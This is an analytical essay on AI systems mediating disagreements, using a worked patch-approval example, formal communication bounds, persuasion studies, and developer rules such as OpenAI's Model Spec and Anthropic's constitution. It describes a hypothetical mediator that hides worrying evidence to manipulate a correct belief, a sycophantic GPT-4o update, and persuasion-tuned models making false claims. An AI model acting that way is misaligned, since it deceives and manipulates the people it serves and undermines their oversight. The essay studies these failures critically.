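A reward model can only fit the comparisons it receives, but an AI that mediates between Ann and Ben can ask them questions. Suppose Ann votes to approve a patch and Ben votes to reject it. As before, a sound patch is worth 9 to each of them and rejection is worth 0. All three sources of disagreement are present, though the AI doesn't know this yet. Ben has seen a test result that Ann has not, he started from a higher prior, and he fears a fault more than she does.

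### Five steps from a split vote

The AI first asks both people for their evidence. Ben has a test result that is three times as likely for a faulty patch as for a sound one. Ann started with a 0.1 probability of a fault, so the result moves her odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 0.25. Ben started at 0.2, and the same result had already moved his odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 0.43.

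Next, the AI asks for their probabilities, which are now 0.25 and 0.43. It then asks the threshold question, how likely a fault would have to be for approving and rejecting to be equally good. Ann answers one in three, which implies a loss of 18, and Ben answers one in seven, which implies a loss of 54.

The fourth step is to check their track records on similar patches. Ben had given 50 patches about a 40 percent chance of a fault, and 12 were faulty. If his forecasts were accurate, 12 or fewer would be faulty less than 2 percent of the time. Ann had given 50 patches about a 25 percent chance, and 13 were faulty. After seeing these figures, Ben lowers his estimate to 25 percent.

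Ann and Ben now agree on the probability and still vote differently, because 0.25 lies between their thresholds. The AI treats this remaining disagreement as a difference of values and looks for a plan that both can accept. A rollback tool that cuts the harm from a fault by two thirds would be enough:

| Stage | Ann's chance of a fault | Ben's chance of a fault | Approval is worth to Ann | Approval is worth to Ben |
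|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mediation | 0.10 | 0.43 | +6.30 | −18.00 |
| After sharing evidence | 0.25 | 0.43 | +2.25 | −18.00 |
| After checking track records | 0.25 | 0.25 | +2.25 | −6.75 |
| With the rollback tool | 0.25 | 0.25 | +5.25 | +2.25 |

Neither vote changes until the last row, so an AI that tracked only the votes would detect no progress in the first four steps, even though they removed the whole disagreement about the probability.

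### What the answers leave open

Sharing evidence shows both people what the test found, but it cannot convey experience that Ben cannot put into words. The AI may also need permission to share the evidence. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) told models that deal with several parties to treat content as confidential when nobody has said whether they may share it. If Ben refuses to let Ann see his result, the AI cannot tell her why they disagree, even though it has the explanation.

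Honest probabilities show how far apart two people are, but not who is right or how to combine their estimates. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng et al., 2025) shows that any fixed rule for turning calibrated forecasters' probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts will sometimes be less accurate than the worst forecaster, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, the events they call 40 percent likely happen 40 percent of the time.

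Suppose Ann and Ben review 200 patches. For 90 of them, both put the probability of a fault at 90 percent, and all 90 are faulty. For another 90, both say 40 percent, and 40 are faulty. For the last 20, one says 90 percent and the other says 40, with Ann giving the higher number on ten and Ben on the other ten, and all 20 are sound. Both people are perfectly calibrated. If each calls a patch faulty whenever their own probability is above one half, each makes 50 mistakes. An AI that applies the same rule to the average of their probabilities makes 60, because the average is 65 percent on all 20 disputed patches. Good track records are therefore not enough to justify averaging. The AI also needs to know who tends to be right when they disagree. Peng et al. found one arrangement that comes with guarantees, in which one forecaster corrects only the other's obvious errors.

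The threshold question separates Ben's values from his estimate of how likely a fault is, but his answer may still depend on other forecasts. He and Ann might both put the harm of an outage at 9 an hour, while she expects an outage to last two hours and he expects six. Their estimated losses would then be 18 and 54, even though they value everything alike. Records of past outages could settle this disagreement, which had looked like a conflict of values. So before bargaining, the AI should ask both of them what they think would happen if the patch failed.

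A track record helps only with questions like the ones it covers, and it doesn't entitle the better forecaster to more say over values.

The last step is the weakest because it works by elimination. It would attribute the disagreement to values even if the cause were a misunderstanding about the word "faulty", evidence that nobody mentioned or a difference in priors. The AI can ask more directly whether Ben would still reject the patch if he accepted Ann's probability. He would, because 0.25 is above his threshold of one in seven. The AI should also ask whether Ann would still accept the patch at Ben's probability. If there had been no track record and Ben had stayed at 0.43, she would have rejected it, so the difference in priors would have mattered too.

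### How much communication agreement takes

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much a group of people and AI systems without a common prior must communicate to reach approximate agreement on many objectives at once. Each objective is a function that scores every possible state of the world between 0 and 1. The group succeeds if, with high enough probability, every two members end up with similar expected scores for every objective.

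| Symbol | Meaning | For Ann, Ben and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | Number of objectives | 1, whether the patch is faulty |
| *N* | Number of people and AI systems | 3 |
| *ε* | How far apart two expected scores may end up | 0.1, say |
| *δ* | Accepted chance of failure | 0.1, say |
| *D* | Number of possible states for each objective | 2, faulty or sound |
| *ν* | Distance between two members' priors | 0.8 for Ann and Ben if they start at 0.1 and 0.5 |

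The prior distance is the smallest total change in probabilities that would give two people the same prior. Ann and Ben differ by 0.4 on "faulty" and by 0.4 on "sound", so their prior distance is 0.8. The distance is zero only if two people share a prior.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case, no method of communicating can succeed with fewer bits than a constant multiple of

*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*)

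This holds even for perfectly rational members with unlimited computing power. A stricter limit applies to "smooth" methods, which must not leave people's beliefs much further apart than their priors were. There the last factor becomes *ν* + log(1/*ε*), so a larger distance between priors costs more. Another class of methods first constructs a common prior by matching people's odds along a chain of states, as in Hellman and Samet's tight structures. If each bit can shift the odds by only a limited factor, the minimum rises to a multiple of

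*M* × *N*² × (*Dν* + log(1/*ε*))

Nayebi also gives a procedure and a limit on the number of messages it needs, again up to a constant:

*M* × *N*² × *D* + *M*³ × *N*⁷ ÷ (*ε*²*δ*²)

The first term covers a stage in which members announce their expected scores and use each other's announcements to rule out states until their beliefs fit a common prior. They then use that prior to run Aaronson's procedure for approximate agreement. The seventh power comes from pessimistic assumptions. If messages have to travel around a ring, the required communication grows with *N*³. Every pair must also succeed, so each pair gets only about 1/*N*² of the accepted chance of failure. The required communication grows with the inverse square of that chance, which adds a factor of *N*⁴.

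If we ignore the constants, the general lower bound for Ann, Ben and the AI is 9 × log₂(10), or about 30 bits. A thousand objectives would need 30,000 bits. That is less than four kilobytes, a trivial amount for a computer, but people answering yes-or-no questions would have to give 30,000 answers between them. If there were a separate objective for every combination of 40 yes-or-no features of a situation, there would be about 1.1 trillion objectives and 33 trillion bits to exchange, which is hopeless. Nayebi calls encoding all human values intractable in this sense, and the paper recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives instead.

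Language models may already have much of the information they need. Training on text does not get around the bound, because the model still has to obtain the bits from somewhere. But when this question came up in the discussion of *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of the results, one reader pointed out that 30 trillion tokens of text hold about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. A model may have learned from text that people dislike being woken at night, but probably not how much Ben dislikes it.

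Limited computing power makes the guarantees far worse. For one person and one AI with a common prior, a single objective and loose tolerances of one half, the upper limit on the number of steps in Nayebi's procedure is a 1 followed by more than ten trillion zeros, though other methods may be much faster. The problem of rare events is harder to avoid. If two members learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples, and their priors differ only over something with a one-in-a-million chance, they will need on the order of a million samples to notice. An AI should therefore ask its overseers directly about rare disasters, because ordinary cases are unlikely to reveal disagreements about them.

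The framework drops the common prior assumption, but its upper bound doesn't cover the simplest case of different priors. The proof relies on the claim that as long as two members disagree, somebody will soon receive a surprising message that rules out some states. Suppose Ann and Ben have no private information, have priors of 0.1 and 0.5, and know this about each other. They can repeat these numbers forever without surprising each other. The procedure works for groups whose members still have something to learn from each other.

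It also gives everyone the same scoring function for each objective. Members can differ about which state is true, and so about the score they expect, but not about how good a given state is. A dispute between Ann and Ben over whether a fault's loss is 18 or 162 has to be modeled as uncertainty about the state, as if there were a correct loss to discover. The bounds therefore measure how hard it is to agree on beliefs about many objectives, not how hard it is to settle a conflict between values.

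### What AI mediators have managed to change

The best-known test of AI mediation used the "Habermas Machine", a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it.

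The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Members' views on the questions also converged, by about eight percentage points on average.

The preference for the machine's statements concerns their wording. Ann and Ben could both sign a statement that the team should install only patches that are safe enough, even if Ann means a chance of a fault below one in three and Ben means below one in seven. The shift in positions goes beyond wording, but it doesn't show whether people's beliefs or values changed. Someone who comes to support votes at 16 may have learned something about how teenagers vote, or may have started to care more about including them. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that the machine does not check facts as a human mediator might. If everyone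 in a group shares a false belief, the machine may repeat it in a well-written statement.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tried to change people's beliefs. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99.2 percent of them true. In a 2025 follow-up, *Just the Facts*, the effect largely disappeared when the AI had to persuade people without using evidence. This is about as clear a case of changing beliefs as such studies offer. But most participants still gave their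 theory some credence afterwards, and there was strong evidence against these theories. There may not be such strong evidence against Ben's forecast about an unusual patch.

A conversation with an AI can change someone's mind without correcting a mistake. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Models were more persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims. Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent and prompting raised it by up to 27 percent, but these methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The study measured agreement with political positions, which mix beliefs with values. People probably changed their positions because they accepted new factual claims, some of which were false.

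None of these studies asked people how bad a policy's effects would have to be for them to oppose it. Researchers could ask this before and after a conversation with the AI, along with what effects people expect the policy to have. If only the expected effects changed, the AI would have changed people's beliefs, but if their threshold for opposing the policy changed, it would have changed their values, which goes beyond the job of a mediator meant to share evidence.

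### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the new version, models should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not adopt one just because they seem likely to prefer it. If Ann asks the AI for the best case for approval, it may make that case, but it should not do so unasked just because she seems to favor approval.

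The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model may point out information or consequences that a person has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. An AI that follows this rule can show Ben the track records, but it cannot record his vote as an approval just because it expects the figures to persuade him.

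The October 2025 version shows how OpenAI wanted models to handle facts and personal choices. In one example, a user thinks that newscasters can read their thoughts. The recommended reply tests the belief without endorsing it, by asking whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. In another, a user asks whether to break up with a partner, and the recommended reply leaves the decision to the user.

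Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, distinguishes facts from values more explicitly. Claude, the company's model, is meant to be reticent about its opinions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the earth, Claude should say so plainly even if some people will not welcome it. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as an attempt to describe a character.

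The constitution treats differing values and ambiguous evidence alike. Both are good reasons for an AI to keep its opinion to itself, but a mediator needs to distinguish them. The AI should propose another test if the evidence about a patch is ambiguous, but another test may leave Ann and Ben just as divided if their values differ. One reader who commented on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay about the 2024 version, made a similar complaint about just presenting both sides of a question. The reader wanted developers to make an AI acutely aware of the distinction between facts and values.

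People disagree about where that line falls. When OpenAI compared public views with the Spec in August 2025, the differences were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Someone who objects when an AI criticizes astrology may think the criticism is false, or may think it is true but disrespectful.

Models also don't always follow the rules. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the 2026 Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published rules, notes that an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Spec prohibited. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A mediator with that fault might tell Ann that her confidence was reasonable and tell Ben the same about his fears,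 which would make both more certain of their views.

### When the AI gets the source wrong

Suppose Ben puts the chance of a fault at 0.25, which is correct, and his loss from one at 54. The AI assumes he is overestimating the risk, so it sends him reassuring results and leaves out the worrying ones until he lowers his estimate to 0.1. He now expects to gain 2.7 from approving the patch and votes for it. At the true probability, his expected gain is −6.75. The AI introduced this error, and because the vote is now unanimous, nobody has any reason to look for it.

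The AI can also make the opposite mistake and treat a factual disagreement as a difference in values. Suppose Ben shares Ann's loss of 18 but wrongly thinks half the patches of a certain kind are faulty, when only one in ten is. The AI thinks he just dislikes outages, so it arranges a compromise in which the team installs every second patch. Each installed patch is worth 6.3 to each of them, so skipping 50 out of a hundred loses each of them 315. Checking the failure records would have ended the dispute, but the AI has no reason to suggest it because it doesn't realize they disagree about the failure rate.

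This second error can be much worse when other people bear the consequences. If one engineer says that a bridge can carry 10 tonnes and another says 20, a mediator who averages the two figures will post a limit of 15 tonnes, and the bridge may collapse under a load within that limit.

For disputes like Ann and Ben's, the first error seems more serious. Bargaining over a fact wastes value, but Ben can still discover that he was wrong, whereas an AI that talks him out of a correct belief removes his reason to check. The AI can guard against both errors by showing both people all the relevant evidence, including the evidence against the outcome it expects, and not trying to change their thresholds. The evidence may resolve Ben's objection if it was factual, and if it was about values, he has only spent a few minutes reviewing the evidence.

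### Why overseers may disguise a disagreement

Ann and Ben may not want the AI to classify their disagreement correctly. Suppose their team has told the AI to average their forecasts but to use Ann's losses, because she is responsible for the product. Ben agrees with her that the chance of a fault is 0.1 but puts the loss at 162. If he says so, the AI approves the patch. If he claims the chance is 0.6, the average rises to 0.35, just above Ann's threshold of one in three, and the AI rejects it. Because the rule counts his forecast but not his losses, Ben has a reason to overstate the chance of a fault when his concern is the size of the loss.

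Track records can expose this exaggeration over time. If Ben gives each of twenty patches a 0.6 probability of being faulty and only two are, the chance of seeing so few from honest and accurate forecasts is about five in a million. But his exaggeration leads the team to reject patches that use would have shown to be sound, so the AI still has to arrange tests of some rejected patches.

Overseers can also have the opposite incentive, to present a factual claim as a moral one, if the developer has told the AI to hold back on moral questions. If Ben expects to lose an argument about failure rates, he can say that he finds any outage unacceptable. The AI can compare this with his other decisions. If he approved a patch last week that he thought had a 10 percent chance of causing an outage, he does accept some risk, unless he can explain why this case is different.

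Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this kind of incentive among their objections to optimizing people's aggregate preferences, and propose that the people concerned negotiate the standards an AI should follow. Ann and Ben could do this by agreeing on a threshold before they see any particular patch. Neither would know which patches the threshold would block, so neither could tailor their answer to get a decision they wanted. But Ben would still know that he fears outages more than Ann does, and could ask for a lower threshold than he needs. Nayebi's bounds describe a best case in which everybody reports honestly, so strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder than the bounds suggest.

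The AI mediator has its own prior about why people disagree. Ben would vote the same way whether he was pessimistic or fearful, so his votes cannot change the odds the AI gives to the two explanations. If it starts out 80 percent sure that people like Ben are misinformed, it will still be 80 percent sure after a thousand votes. Developers may have given it that figure unintentionally through its training examples. Ben should therefore be able to see how the AI has classified his objection and dispute the classification.

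The AI's opinion of the patch can also decide the outcome. After Ann and Ben have shared their evidence but before they check track records, their probabilities are 0.25 and 0.43. The average is about 0.34, just above Ann's threshold of one in three, so the AI rejects the patch. If the AI adds its own estimate of 0.1 as a third forecast, the average falls to 0.26 and it approves. The AI may well be the best forecaster of the three, so its estimate shouldn't be ignored, but Ann and Ben should see it separately, with the evidence for it, and decide how much weight to give it. The same model may be mediating for thousands of other teams, and a wrong prior would push all their decisions in the same direction.
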